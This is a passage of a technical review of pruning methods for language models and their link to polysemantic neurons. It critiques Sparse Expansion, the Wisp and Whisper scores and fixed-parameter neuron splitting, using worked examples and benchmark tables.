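The ordinary neuron's experts all produce values in about the same range, while the Wasserstein neuron's experts cover different parts of its output distribution, including the parts far from the main peak. Together, the Wasserstein neuron's experts reproduce the distribution's irregular shape much better than a single pruned copy of the neuron does.

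Sawmya and colleagues then measured WD and MD within each cluster and averaged them, weighting each cluster by its size. WD fell in 98% of Wasserstein neurons, by a median of 42%. MD fell in 96% of them, but by a median of only 9%.

The fall in WD indicates that the clusters often correspond, at least in part, to the peaks in a neuron's output distribution. This wasn't guaranteed, because K-means uses only the inputs to the matrix and no neuron's outputs. If a neuron outputs about 0 for one cluster and about 10 for another, with a little normal noise in each, its overall distribution has two peaks, but its distribution within each cluster is normal.

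The small fall in MD suggests that the experts' task has changed less than the drop in WD implies. A neuron has a high MD if it separates similar inputs, and K-means puts similar inputs in the same cluster. If "for" and "the" reach the layer as neighbouring vectors, they will probably go to the same expert, which then still has to separate them. (MD also divides by the largest distance between inputs, which is smaller within a cluster, so the 9% is not a direct measure of how many difficult pairs the clusters separate.)

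An expert can also do fairly well without making such distinctions. Suppose a cluster contains the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), which a neuron with weights (1, 1) maps to 11 and 9. The best copy with one weight is (1, 0), which outputs 10 for both. This copy matches the neuron's average output on the cluster but loses the difference between the two inputs. With many clusters, such copies could reproduce the shape of the neuron's distribution quite well and still fail on the pairs that give the neuron its high MD. Measuring the error on those pairs separately would show how common this is.

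WD also helps predict which neurons benefit most. In Pythia 1.4B and Llama 2 7B, it explained more of the variation in relative improvement than the mean or variance of a neuron's outputs, neither of which was useful in Llama. The advantage of high-WD neurons also grew as sparsity rose from 80% to 90%. This is good evidence that neurons with unusual output distributions tend to be more sensitive to clustering, but WD can't measure how many meanings these neurons have.

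In another experiment, Sawmya and colleagues again used Llama 3 8B with 3% of its neurons pruned. They expanded only the pruned neurons into 16 experts and measured how much performance the model regained. It regained a lot when the pruned neurons were Wasserstein neurons and much less when they were random ones. They attribute this difference to the random neurons' lower entanglement. A simpler explanation is that pruning random neurons had done little damage, so there was little to recover. It would be fairer to compare the share of lost performance that each group recovered than the amount.

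### Counting features and weights

Sparse Expansion was also meant to test the idea, from the theory of superposition, that a layer needs fewer weights if its inputs contain fewer features. Changing the number of clusters changes how varied each expert's inputs are, without altering the trained model.

Sawmya and colleagues estimate the number of effective features in a set of inputs as the number of principal components needed to account for most of the variance. If four components account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the variance in a cluster's inputs, for example, three are enough to reach 90%. The researchers then plot frontiers that show the fewest weights the layer needs for a given number of effective features, using logarithmic scales on both axes. If a frontier is a straight line with slope $b$, the required number of weights grows as the number of features to the power $b$.

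Adler and Shavit's bound is on the order of $d'\log d'$ bits for $d'$ computed features. Doubling the number of features from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the bound by about 2.2, which suggests looking for a slope of about 1.14 on a log-log plot.

However, PCA is a poor way to count features in superposition. It can never find more components than the inputs have dimensions, however many features share those dimensions. PCA would count only two features in the toy network that arranged five as a pentagon. It also gives most weight to directions with large variance, so a few channels with very large values can determine the result. Finally, the bound concerns the features a layer computes, while PCA describes the vectors that enter the layer.

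We should also expect a relation between the PCA count and the number of weights from linear algebra alone. If a cluster's inputs span only $k$ dimensions, any neuron has a copy with at most $k$ nonzero weights that gives exactly the same outputs on that cluster. For example, suppose every input in a cluster is a multiple of (1, 2, 4). A neuron with weights (1, 1, 1) outputs 7 for (1, 2, 4), as does a copy whose only nonzero weight is 7/4 on the third channel, and the two agree on every multiple. This argument holds regardless of what the inputs mean or whether features overlap.

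The frontiers therefore usefully describe how varied inputs can be before a sparse neuron fails. They are weak evidence about superposition, because a layer without superposition would show a similar relation.

### Accuracy

The benefits for the whole model are real but moderate. Sawmya and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B to 50% sparsity with four methods, using 16 clusters for Sparse Expansion. ARC and SciQ consist of science questions, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and MMLU tests general knowledge:

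| Method | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | LAMBADA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 65.5 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 91.4 | 37.7 |
| Magnitude | 45.2 | 22.4 | 4.7 | 67.1 | 23.5 |
| Wanda | 50.8 | 23.6 | 31.5 | 85.2 | 25.4 |
| SparseGPT | 55.6 | 24.4 | 31.6 | 86.8 | 25.0 |
| Sparse Expansion | 57.7 | 27.0 | 35.8 | 87.5 | 28.7 |

Sparse Expansion scores best on every test. MMLU has four answer options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model pruned with SparseGPT has lost all measurable ability on this test. Sparse Expansion keeps 3.7 of the 12.7 points that the dense model scores above guessing. It also scored best on all four tests that Sawmya and colleagues ran on Pythia 1.4B. They present these benchmarks as tests on data unlike the calibration text. The results therefore count in the method's favour, because clusters built from one kind of text could easily have been useless for another.

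For larger models, they report perplexity on WikiText-2. Some settings combine pruning with quantisation, which stores each remaining weight with fewer bits:

| Compression | Llama 2 7B, SparseGPT | Llama 2 7B, Sparse Expansion | Llama 2 70B, SparseGPT | Llama 2 70B, Sparse Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% unstructured | 5.71 | 5.58 | 3.90 | 3.88 |
| 2:4 | 6.98 | 6.45 | 4.80 | 4.67 |
| 2:4 and 4-bit weights | 7.28 | 6.57 | 4.90 | 4.76 |
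| 2:4 and 3-bit weights | 13.08 | 7.08 | 5.26 | 5.06 |

The dense 7B and 70B models have perplexities of 5.12 and 3.32. At 50% sparsity, Sparse Expansion undoes about a fifth of the perplexity increase from SparseGPT in the 7B model, but only 4% in the 70B model. The gain is larger with the 2:4 pattern. The most striking result, with 3-bit weights on the 7B model, may be due more to the baseline than to the experts. Going from 4 to 3 bits nearly doubled SparseGPT's perplexity on that model, but raised it only from 6.11 to 6.51 on the 13B model.

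Adding experts keeps helping, at least up to 32. In Llama 2 7B, two experts brought very little, but each doubling after that lowered perplexity by roughly the same amount. Perplexity doesn't level off within this range, although one would expect it to if the inputs fell into a few natural groups that each had their own expert. Some neurons in Pythia 1.4B, however, gained very little beyond eight experts. Sawmya and colleagues suggest using this to balance performance against memory.

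### Speed

Each token uses only one expert, so Sparse Expansion needs about as much arithmetic per token as ordinary pruning, plus the cost of routing. The largest speedup that Sawmya and colleagues report is 4.8 times, but this figure also includes 4-bit quantisation. They measured single layers with the 2:4 pattern and 4-bit weights on one consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090. The times are in microseconds:

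| Layer size | Dense | Sparse Expansion | Same compression, one copy | Speedup with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k × 12k | 132 | 76 | 26.8 | 1.7 |
| 4k × 22k | 227 | 76 | 44.7 | 3.0 |
| 11k × 4k | 114 | 75 | 24.4 | 1.5 |
| 8k × 10k | 220 | 76 | 42.3 | 2.9 |
| 8k × 57k | 1,168 | 241 | 216 | 4.8 |
| 28k × 8k | 556 | 138 | 109 | 4.0 |

The fourth column shows that a single compressed copy without experts is faster at every size, with speedups between 4.7 and 5.4 times, so all of the speedup comes from compression and the experts reduce it. Much of the speedup probably comes from quantisation, since Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of only about 1.6 times from 2:4 sparsity alone. The four smaller layers all take about 76 microseconds with experts, which suggests that fixed overhead accounts for most of their running time. Sawmya and colleagues used a linear layer in place of the router,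 which they regard as an upper limit on the router's overhead.

They timed single inputs, and results could be less favourable for larger batches. When a server processes many tokens at once, the tokens will go to different experts, so it may have to read all 16 from memory, whereas with one compressed copy it reads the same weights for every token. Sawmya and colleagues don't give speeds for a whole model, and they say the method is probably not practical without further optimisation.

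### Does the gain come from more stored weights?

Sixteen experts at 50% sparsity hold 8 times as many nonzero weights as the dense layer. At 90% they still hold 1.6 times as many, and they match the dense layer only at 93.75%. Quantisation reduces the memory, but 16 experts with the 2:4 pattern and 4-bit weights still need about three times as much as the dense 16-bit layer, including the bits that record where the zeros are.

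The feed-forward blocks contain two thirds of the weights in Llama 2 7B, so expanding them all at 50% sparsity multiplies the model's nonzero weights by about 5.7, from 6.7 billion to roughly 38 billion. The expanded model has a perplexity of 5.58, compared with 5.12 for the original and 4.57 for a dense Llama 2 13B, which has about a third as many weights as the expanded model. Sparse Expansion uses less computation per token than either dense model, but it only makes sense if computation is scarce and memory is plentiful.

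I think the clusters contribute to the benefit and the extra weights don't explain all of it. If Sparse Expansion divided the inputs at random, each expert would see nearly the same mixture of inputs, and SparseGPT would produce nearly the same sparse matrix 16 times. Those copies would take up just as much memory as experts built from clusters but would help very little.

 The weights have to differ between experts to be useful, and they differ because the clusters do.

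It remains possible that almost any consistent division of the inputs would work about as well as K-means. Three comparisons would help to settle this:

| Comparison | What it would test | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Random clusters of the same size | whether extra copies help without any specialisation | no |
| An arbitrary fixed rule, such as the first letter of the token | whether grouping similar inputs matters | no |
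| Other uses of the same memory and computation | whether experts are a good way to spend them | no |

The closest thing to a control is the experiment that expanded equal numbers of Wasserstein and random neurons in Llama 3 8B. Both groups received the same number of extra weights, but the Wasserstein neurons benefited more, so the value of extra weights depends on which neurons receive them. Because the clusters were of the same kind in both groups, the experiment can't separate the effect of the clusters from that of the extra weights.

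Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so 16 experts pruned with it could share one dense matrix and differ only in which weights they skip. Each weight would need 16 bits for its value and one bit per expert, which is twice the dense memory instead of eight times. Comparing this version with the SparseGPT version would show how much of the gain comes from keeping different weights for each cluster and how much comes from adjusting them.

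These comparisons wouldn't show that the experts are easier to understand, and Sawmya and colleagues don't test whether people find them easier. The experts may not be, because all neurons in a matrix share the same 16 clusters, and the roughly 11,000 neurons in a Llama 2 7B gate projection are unlikely to have meanings that all divide the same way. Foote's neuron embeddings, by contrast, give each neuron its own clusters. Pruning may also be unnecessary for understanding the neurons. If all program code goes to one cluster, the original neuron A already responds only to brackets there. Removing its unused weight for determiners makes the copy smaller but doesn't change what the copy responds to in that cluster.

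### From a faster model to an experimental framework

The claims about Sparse Expansion changed considerably within a year, while the main results stayed much the same. Kong (2024), an MIT master's thesis also titled *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement*, presented the method as a way to make language models more efficient and claimed that it beat all other one-shot pruning methods at the same amount of arithmetic per token. The June 2024 version by Sawmya and colleagues made the same claim and added that the method speeds up inference. Neither abstract mentions polysemantic neurons.

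The version published at ICLR in 2025 opens its abstract with polysemantic neurons and calls Sparse Expansion an experimental framework for disentangling them. It moves the perplexity comparisons and layer timings to the appendix. Kong and colleagues, who include three of the original authors, wrote in 2026 that the method suits analysis better than practical pruning because it spreads the weights over 16 experts.

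Giving up the efficiency claim was reasonable, given how much memory the method uses. Perplexity and reconstruction error were the right measures for a compression method, but the newer claim, that the method disentangles polysemantic neurons, should be judged by whether each copy responds to fewer unrelated features. The published version adds measurements of WD and MD within clusters, but neither measures how many features a copy responds to.

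### Grouping neurons instead of copying them

Other methods turn a dense layer into experts without storing more feed-forward weights. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is based on the observation that few neurons in ReLU models are active at once. In a 700-million-parameter version of Google's T5, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. If the inactive neurons are known in advance, the model can skip them.

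The method sorts a block's neurons into groups of 32, and each group becomes an expert. It can cluster the neurons by their weights, on the assumption that neurons with similar weights are active together. Alternatively, it can build a graph of how often and how strongly each pair of neurons is active together on training data, then divide the graph so that strongly connected neurons stay in the same group. A small network then learns to predict each group's total activation for a given input, and the model runs only the groups with the highest predictions.

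Sorting the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, because the output is a sum over neurons and can be added in any order. Errors arise only when the router skips a group with active neurons. The converted models kept over 95% of their performance on language tasks while using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward weights for each input. With 25% of the weights, they ran twice as fast on CPUs and 1.2 times as fast on GPUs. Zhang and colleagues also tried random groups, and found that groups based on joint activity, combined with the trained router, worked best. Sparse Expansion lacks this kind of comparison.

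Grouping neurons does not make them less polysemantic, and polysemantic neurons may make grouping work less well. In the earlier example of feature channels, neurons 1, 4 and 7 together detect French determiners, and neurons 1, 5 and 9 detect brackets in code. Neuron 1 can belong to only one group. If it is grouped with 4 and 7, the model has to run that group as well as the one with 5 and 9 for every bracket. Sparse Expansion avoids this problem by giving each expert its own copy of neuron 1, but this uses more memory. The converted models use 10% to 30% of their neurons, even though fewer than 5% are usually active. Polysemantic neurons might explain this gap, but imperfect routing could also cause it.

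Most current models use gated layers with SiLU, where few values are exactly zero. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) adapts the method to these layers by clustering the rows of the gate matrix and dividing the up and down matrices into the same groups. Clustering by the gate makes sense because a gate value near zero makes the product small, unless the up neuron's output is very large.

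*Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) starts from models that already have experts and treats each neuron inside an expert as a tiny expert, instead of dividing the neurons into fixed groups. The router first picks the usual experts, then the model computes all their gate values and uses only the neurons with the largest ones. In existing mixture-of-experts models, most of these gate values were very small. A neuron that serves two features causes no difficulty here because the model can select it alongside different neurons each time, although the neuron still has both meanings.

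A third approach, sparse upcycling, which Komatsuzaki and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts each expert as a full copy of the dense block and then trains the experts and a router together. This is closer to the repair proposed in *Incidental polysemanticity*, which also duplicates neurons and trains them further. Sawmya and colleagues deliberately avoided retraining so that they could follow the same neuron across all experts, so their results can't show whether the copies would have specialised further with more training.

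## Pruning methods that preserve differences between outputs

Sparse Expansion limits the damage from pruning by storing 16 copies of each matrix. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong and colleagues keep a single copy and change only how they choose which weights to remove. Because Wasserstein neurons are fragile and send similar inputs to different outputs, Kong and colleagues argue that pruning should preserve the differences between a layer's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Their three methods beat Wanda and SparseGPT in nearly every test, but the gains are moderate, and much of them seems to have little to do with Wasserstein neurons.

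### Scoring weights by differences

For any two inputs to a linear layer,

$$Wx_1 - Wx_2 = W(x_1 - x_2)$$

The layer maps the difference between two inputs to the difference between their outputs. So an existing pruning method will preserve output differences if it is calibrated on input differences.

To get these, Kong and colleagues shuffle the tokens of each calibration sequence, pair every token's vector with the one that lands in its place, and subtract. The results form a matrix $\Delta X$. Their simplest method, Wisp, is Wanda with $\Delta X$ in place of $X$:

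$$S_{ij}^{\text{Wisp}} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert \Delta X_j\rVert_2$$

Suppose a neuron has weights 1 and 2. Over four tokens its first channel is always 10, and its second is 1, −1, 1, −1. The neuron outputs 12, 8, 12, 8 and has to lose one weight:

| Method | Score of first weight | Score of second weight | Outputs after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 20 | 4 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Wisp, pairing neighbouring tokens | 0 | 8 | 2, −2, 2, −2 |

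Wanda keeps the large constant channel, so the neuron gives the same output for every token, with a squared error of 4 per token. Wisp keeps the small varying channel, which preserves the gap of 4 but makes every output 10 too low, for a squared error of 100 per token. Wisp is therefore better only if the rest of the network depends more on the gap than on the correct level.

Wisp uses the same differences for all neurons in a layer. Wisp+ chooses pairs for each neuron separately, because Kong, Ning and colleagues had found that different Wasserstein neurons separate different kinds of tokens. It ranks the pairs by how far apart the neuron sends them per unit of distance,

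$$r_{i,\ell} = \frac{|w_i\,\Delta x_\ell|}{\lVert\Delta x_\ell\rVert_2}$$

and keeps the top 0.5%, about 20 pairs in a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The score is $|W_{ij}|$ times channel $j$'s average absolute difference over those pairs.

The third method, Whisper, applies the idea to SparseGPT and so also adjusts the surviving weights. It replaces most of the matrix $H = XX^\top$ with $H_\Delta = \Delta X\Delta X^\top$, rescaled to the same average diagonal:

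$$\widetilde H = 0.01\,H + 0.99\,\frac{\operatorname{tr} H}{\operatorname{tr} H_\Delta}\,H_\Delta$$

The 1% of $H$ keeps the outputs near their original level. When Kong and colleagues pruned whole models to 2:4 sparsity, perplexity fell as they reduced this share from 100%, but rose again below about 0.1%. In one gate matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller share preserved output differences better, but the ordinary outputs became less accurate and the neurons' average outputs drifted.

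Kong and colleagues use these scores only for the gate and up projections. Wanda or SparseGPT prunes the rest of the model as usual.

### How well they work

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 at 2:4 sparsity and, in brackets, the average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Because of the cost, Kong and colleagues did not run the benchmarks on the 405B model.

| Model | No pruning | Wanda | Wisp | Wisp+ | SparseGPT | Whisper |
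|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 (53.2) | 10.53 (39.4) | 9.52 (40.4) | 9.20 (40.8) | 8.18 (41.2) | 7.56 (42.0) |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 (57.0) | 7.79 (43.9) | 7.36 (45.5) | 7.24 (46.0) | 6.69 (44.9) | 6.29 (46.6) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 (65.2) | 4.97 (57.1) | 4.86 (57.6) | 4.81 (57.8) | 4.71 (57.1) | 4.51 (58.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 (61.5) | 18.87 (36.8) | 17.65 (38.0) | 16.70 (38.4) | 11.19 (41.6) | 10.18 (42.2) |
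| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 (70.6) | 7.84 (56.8) | 7.61 (57.8) | 7.51 (58.0) | 6.78 (57.0) | 6.40 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.50 | 4.20 | 4.06 |

Whisper has the lowest perplexity in every row. It undoes about 20% of the perplexity increase from SparseGPT on Llama 2 7B and 5% on the 405B model. It recovers 3% to 17% of the benchmark performance lost with SparseGPT, so a model pruned with Whisper is still much worse than the original. Sparse Expansion undid 28% of the perplexity increase on Llama 2 7B, but it stores far more weights and was compared with a different SparseGPT baseline.

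Wisp+ has a higher perplexity than SparseGPT in every comparison, yet it scores better on the benchmarks for three of the five models. One reason for this discrepancy may be that SparseGPT has an advantage on text similar to its calibration data.

The methods hardly differ at 50% unstructured sparsity. On Llama 2 7B, Whisper lowers SparseGPT's perplexity from 6.09 to 6.04 at 50% sparsity and from 10.64 to 9.46 at 65%. Kong and colleagues report that at 65% Wisp+ closes 67% to 78% of the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT on the three Llama 2 models. On the Llama 3.1 models, by the same calculation, it closes only 21% to 32%.

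Whisper also had the lowest perplexity on Mistral 7B, two Qwen3 models and two of IBM's Granite 4.1 models, though on Qwen3 14B its perplexity was only 0.15 lower than SparseGPT's. Kong and colleagues did not test models with experts or retrain the pruned models.

The better scores cost little extra pruning time. These are the times in seconds on one NVIDIA H100:

| Model | Wanda | Wisp | Wisp+ | SparseGPT | Whisper |
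|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49 | 51 | 144 | 348 | 374 |
| Llama 2 70B | 420 | 434 | 1,476 | 3,279 | 3,520 |

Kong and colleagues also combined their scores with two stronger pruning methods, RIA and ALPS. RIA refines Wanda by dividing each weight by the total size of the weights in its row and column. ALPS solves the same reconstruction problem as SparseGPT with a slower but better optimiser. On Llama 2, adding Wisp or Wisp+ to RIA lowered perplexity in all nine settings, and adding Whisper to ALPS lowered it in eight of them.

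But the gains overlap with those of the stronger methods. At 2:4 sparsity on Llama 2 7B, Whisper lowers SparseGPT's perplexity by 0.62 but ALPS's by only 0.18. In the same setting, combining RIA with Wisp+ gives a perplexity of 9.34, worse than the 9.20 from Wisp+ alone. Whisper may be most useful as a faster substitute for ALPS, since on Llama 2 70B it comes within 0.01 of ALPS's perplexity in a fifth of the time.

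To find where the new scores help, Kong and colleagues pruned one type of matrix at a time in Llama 2 7B, again with the 2:4 pattern:

| Pruned part | Wanda | Wisp | Wisp+ | SparseGPT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 5.841 | 5.816 | 5.722 | 5.456 | 5.420 |
| Up | 5.576 | 5.570 | 5.572 | 5.469 | 5.470 |
| Gate and up | 6.785 | 6.641 | 6.504 | 6.018 | 5.902 |
| Down | 5.629 | 5.676 | 5.732 | 5.527 | 5.541 |
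| Attention | 6.704 | 6.762 | 6.627 | 5.750 | 5.774 |

They see this as matching the location of Wasserstein neurons, which are rare in down matrices. The match is only partial, since the up matrix on its own gains almost nothing. Gate and up matrices receive the same inputs, so input statistics alone can't explain why the gate benefits more.

### How much of the gain comes from ignoring the mean

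Kong and colleagues point out that the random pairs in Wisp and Whisper are not essential. In the example, half of all random pairs have the same value in the second channel and half differ by 2, so the average squared difference is 2. This is twice the channel's variance, and the same holds for any channel. For the whole matrix,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta X\Delta X^\top\big] = 2\,X_c X_c^\top$$

where $X_c$ is $X$ with each channel's mean subtracted. The factor of 2 changes no ranking, and Whisper's rescaling cancels it. Wisp therefore amounts to Wanda with centred inputs. When Kong and colleagues replaced the random pairs with centring, perplexity changed by at most 0.05 in any of nine settings on Llama 2.

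Earlier pruning methods also used variance in this way. *STADE* (2025) scores weights by the standard deviation of their channel where inputs have a nonzero mean, and uses Wanda's score elsewhere. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removes whole channels, scoring each by its variance times the squared length of its column of weights. With half of LLaMA-7B removed, this score gave a perplexity of 31.80, compared with 34.09 for a score based on Wanda's. *The Sparsity Whisperer* cites neither paper. Its main additions are the difference-based matrix in Whisper and the neuron-specific pairs in Wisp+.

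There is one important difference. An and colleagues add a bias to each neuron that restores the average contribution of the removed channels, and found that this helped more as they pruned more. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) likewise replaces removed neurons with their average activation, which it moves into the next layer's bias. Wisp has no such correction. If a channel has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, deleting its weight $w$ causes an average squared error of

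$$w^2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

Adding a bias of $w\mu$ would remove the first term and leave $w^2\sigma^2$, which Wisp's score measures. In the example, a bias of 10 would restore the outputs 12 and 8 exactly.

Without the bias, Wanda's score gives the correct error for deleting a single weight, while Wisp's score omits part of it, so Wisp's lower perplexity is a little surprising. The most natural explanation, which Kong and colleagues favour, is that the model depends more on differences between a neuron's outputs than on their level. The experiments with Whisper support this, since reducing the share of $H$ made the ordinary outputs less accurate while perplexity improved. Still, every channel and neuron has variance, so this explanation doesn't require neurons that separate similar inputs. Adding a bias to Wisp would test how much the lost level matters, and would need only one extra number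 per neuron.

### What the choice of pairs adds

Centring can't reproduce pairs that someone chooses deliberately. Kong and colleagues tried a version of Wisp that pairs each token with its nearest neighbour in the same sequence. Random pairs mostly reflect large differences between tokens, while nearest neighbours give more weight to channels that vary between similar ones. These are the perplexities at 65% sparsity:

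| Model | Wanda | Centred Wisp | Wisp, nearest neighbours | Wisp+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.81 | 14.56 | 14.14 | 13.17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.33 | 9.58 | 9.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.89 | 5.60 | 5.53 | 5.44 |

Using nearest neighbours helps a little here and at 2:4 sparsity, but not at 50%, and it raises the pruning time by 30% to 65%. The gain is the cleanest evidence that separating similar inputs matters in itself, because only the choice of pairs changes. It is much smaller than the gain from centring. Across the Llama 2 models, at 2:4 and 65% sparsity, the step from Wanda to Wisp accounts for 64% to 78% of the improvement from Wanda to Wisp+. On Llama 3.1 8B at 65% sparsity, it accounts for only a quarter, although no version without weight updates gets below a perplexity of 30 there.

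Wisp+ goes further because it takes account of what each neuron does with a difference. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 1) and can keep only one. Many pairs of inputs differ by (4, −4, 0), which leaves its output unchanged, and a few differ by (0, 0, 2), which changes it by 2. Wisp gives the first two weights the highest scores and deletes the third, so the neuron responds to a difference it used to ignore and misses the one it used to detect. Wisp+ selects the second kind of pair and keeps the third weight, which reproduces every output difference exactly. (If the neuron could keep two weights, Wisp would do better on the common pairs, since its two surviving weights would still cancel.)

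Wisp+ selects the pairs of inputs whose difference, $\Delta x$, lines up best with the neuron's weights. Doubling $\Delta x$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator of $r$, so the distance between the inputs does not affect their ranking. Despite its motivation, Wisp+ therefore does not particularly select similar inputs.

Pairs can also reflect meaning. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, use sentences that differ only in a social group, such as the same claim about women and about men. They keep the ordinary reconstruction terms for both sentences and add one for the difference:

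$$H = X_0X_0^\top + X_1X_1^\top + 2\,\Delta X\Delta X^\top$$

The pruned models were tested on questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people is likely to fail a driving test. With a quarter of the weights removed, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "not stated" on 60.5% of the questions in one benchmark, compared with 35.6% after SparseGPT, and perplexity was almost the same. The choice of pairs can evidently change specific behaviour. But the unpruned model scored only 30.1%, so preserving its output differences doesn't explain why the pruned model did so much better.

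### Do the methods protect Wasserstein neurons?

Kong and colleagues measured how well each method preserves mapping difficulty (MD) in the 1% of neurons with the highest MD in the second gate matrix of Llama 3.1 8B. Wisp+ preserved it best, especially at high sparsity. Wisp did about as well as Wanda, even with nearest neighbours, so its lower perplexity probably doesn't come from protecting these neurons.

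The result is less impressive for Wisp+ than it sounds. Wisp+ selects pairs by $r$, and a neuron's MD is the average of $r$ over all pairs, multiplied by a constant. Keeping the weights behind the largest values of $r$ should preserve that average well, even though, as Kong and colleagues stress, the method doesn't use MD.

They also found that Wasserstein neurons have more weights with very high Wisp+ scores than random neurons do. Wasserstein neurons still don't keep more weights, because Wisp+, like Wanda, prunes every neuron to the same sparsity.

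Another experiment tested which neurons benefit from having their own pairs. In Llama 2 7B at 2:4 sparsity, Kong and colleagues applied Wisp+ to a growing share of neurons, starting with those of highest MD, and Wisp to the rest. Perplexity fell fastest at the start and kept falling as they included more neurons, but including the last 20% or so, which had the lowest MD, lowered it little further. Kong and colleagues conclude that many neurons in these layers separate inputs, not only the Wasserstein neurons.

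The steep start might not depend on which neurons come first, since gains might shrink in any order as more neurons get their own pairs. Adding neurons in random order would test this. The broad benefit is easier to interpret, because almost any neuron should gain from a score that takes account of its own weights, just as almost any neuron gains from Sparse Expansion. Neither result measures how many meanings a neuron has.

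## Small networks: splitting neurons without adding weights

Sparse Expansion and the Wisp methods start from a trained model and try to preserve its performance. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instead try to improve small networks by spreading the same number of weights over more neurons, which clearly helps when the network is narrow. They think it helps because fewer features interfere with each other, but some of their results fit other explanations at least as well.

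### How the split works

The method, fixed-parameter expansion, replaces each neuron with $\alpha$ sub-neurons and divides the incoming weights among them, so that each input coordinate reaches only one sub-neuron. Neuron A from the first section, with weights (3, 3, 0), could become (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The first sub-neuron then responds only to determiners and the second only to brackets, and together they still have two nonzero weights. Every sub-neuron runs on every input but receives only some of its coordinates, whereas Sparse Expansion would send each whole input to one copy of neuron A and leave the other copies idle.

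Neuron A is a favourable case because each of its features has its own coordinate. If a feature were spread over all the coordinates, dividing them would also split the feature.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the procedure is:

1. Train the dense network for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), which brings it close to its final accuracy.
2. Copy each neuron $\alpha$ times and give each copy a separate share of the incoming weights.
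3. Give every copy the neuron's bias and outgoing weights.
4. Delete the smallest weights until the number of nonzero weights is back to the original.
5. Train for another 25 epochs with the zeros fixed. The dense network gets the same extra training.

Step 4 can remove a lot. A network with 512 inputs, 4 neurons and 100 output classes has 2,448 weights. Splitting each neuron in four raises this to 3,648, because the outgoing weights quadruple, so the method has to delete a third of them. (The count leaves out biases.)

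The split also changes what the network computes, since ReLU acts on each part separately. If the two halves of a neuron contribute 5 and −4, the original neuron outputs 1, while the sub-neurons output 5 and 0. Later training has to correct for this change.

### Eight clauses and eight neurons

Kong and colleagues use a logical task so that they know the features in advance. The network receives 32 inputs, divided into 8 non-overlapping clauses of 4, and should output yes if all four inputs of at least one clause are on. Each clause counts as one feature. Inputs that are on have values between 3 and 3.5, and the others between 0 and 0.5.

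A dense network with 8 neurons reached an accuracy of 78.7%. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 88.7% when the split was random, and to 99.4% when it kept the four inputs of each clause together. Training in this example ran for 1,000 epochs before and after the split, instead of 25, to make the patterns in the weights easier to see. The accuracies have no error bars.

The random split is the fairer comparison with the dense network, because splitting by clause gives the network the grouping of inputs, a large part of what it has to learn.

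The dense network has enough neurons to solve the task. One solution gives each neuron weight 1 on the four inputs of its own clause, weight 0 on all others, and a bias of −11. If all four inputs are on, they add up to at least 12, and if only three are on, they add up to at most 11, so the neuron is active only if its clause is true. Eight such neurons solve the task perfectly using only 32 of the 256 incoming weights, but training doesn't find this solution. The extra neurons therefore seem to help here by making training easier, so this case is closer to the accidental sharing described earlier than to sharing caused by a scarcity of neurons. Scarcity can be a cause only when there are more clauses than neurons.

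### Collisions and coverage

Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions. A neuron covers a clause if it is connected to all $k$ of the clause's inputs, and two clauses collide in a neuron that covers both. In a dense network with $r$ neurons and $C$ clauses, every pair of clauses collides in every neuron, so there are $r\binom{C}{2}$ collisions. A network with 8 neurons and 8 clauses has 224 collisions.

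After a random split there are $\alpha r$ sub-neurons, each connected to a share $1/\alpha$ of the inputs. A sub-neuron covers two given clauses only if it is connected to all $2k$ of their inputs, which has a probability of about $\alpha^{-2k}$. The expected number of collisions therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{\alpha r\binom{C}{2}\,\alpha^{-2k}}{r\binom{C}{2}} = \alpha^{-(2k-1)}$$

For $\alpha = 2$ and $k = 4$, this is 1/128, so the 224 collisions fall to an expected 1.75. The formula assumes many inputs. If each sub-neuron has exactly 16 of the 32 inputs, the expected number is 0.55.

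But the split also breaks up individual clauses. A random halving keeps all four inputs of a clause on the same side with probability $2\cdot(1/2)^4 = 1/8$. With eight neurons, each halved separately, the clause stays whole in at least one of them with probability

$$1-(7/8)^8 \approx 0.66$$

or 0.57 if the halves are exactly equal. On average, about three of the eight clauses are then not whole anywhere, and the chance that all eight survive is only a few percent.

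This is hard to square with the claim that the split preserves coverage with high probability. The paper's own condition for missing a clause with probability at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$r > \alpha^{k-1}\ln(C/\varepsilon)$$

For 8 clauses and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this requires 41 neurons before the split if $\alpha = 2$ and 325 if $\alpha = 4$, but the example has only 8 neurons. Coverage is therefore assured only in fairly wide networks, where the method helps least.

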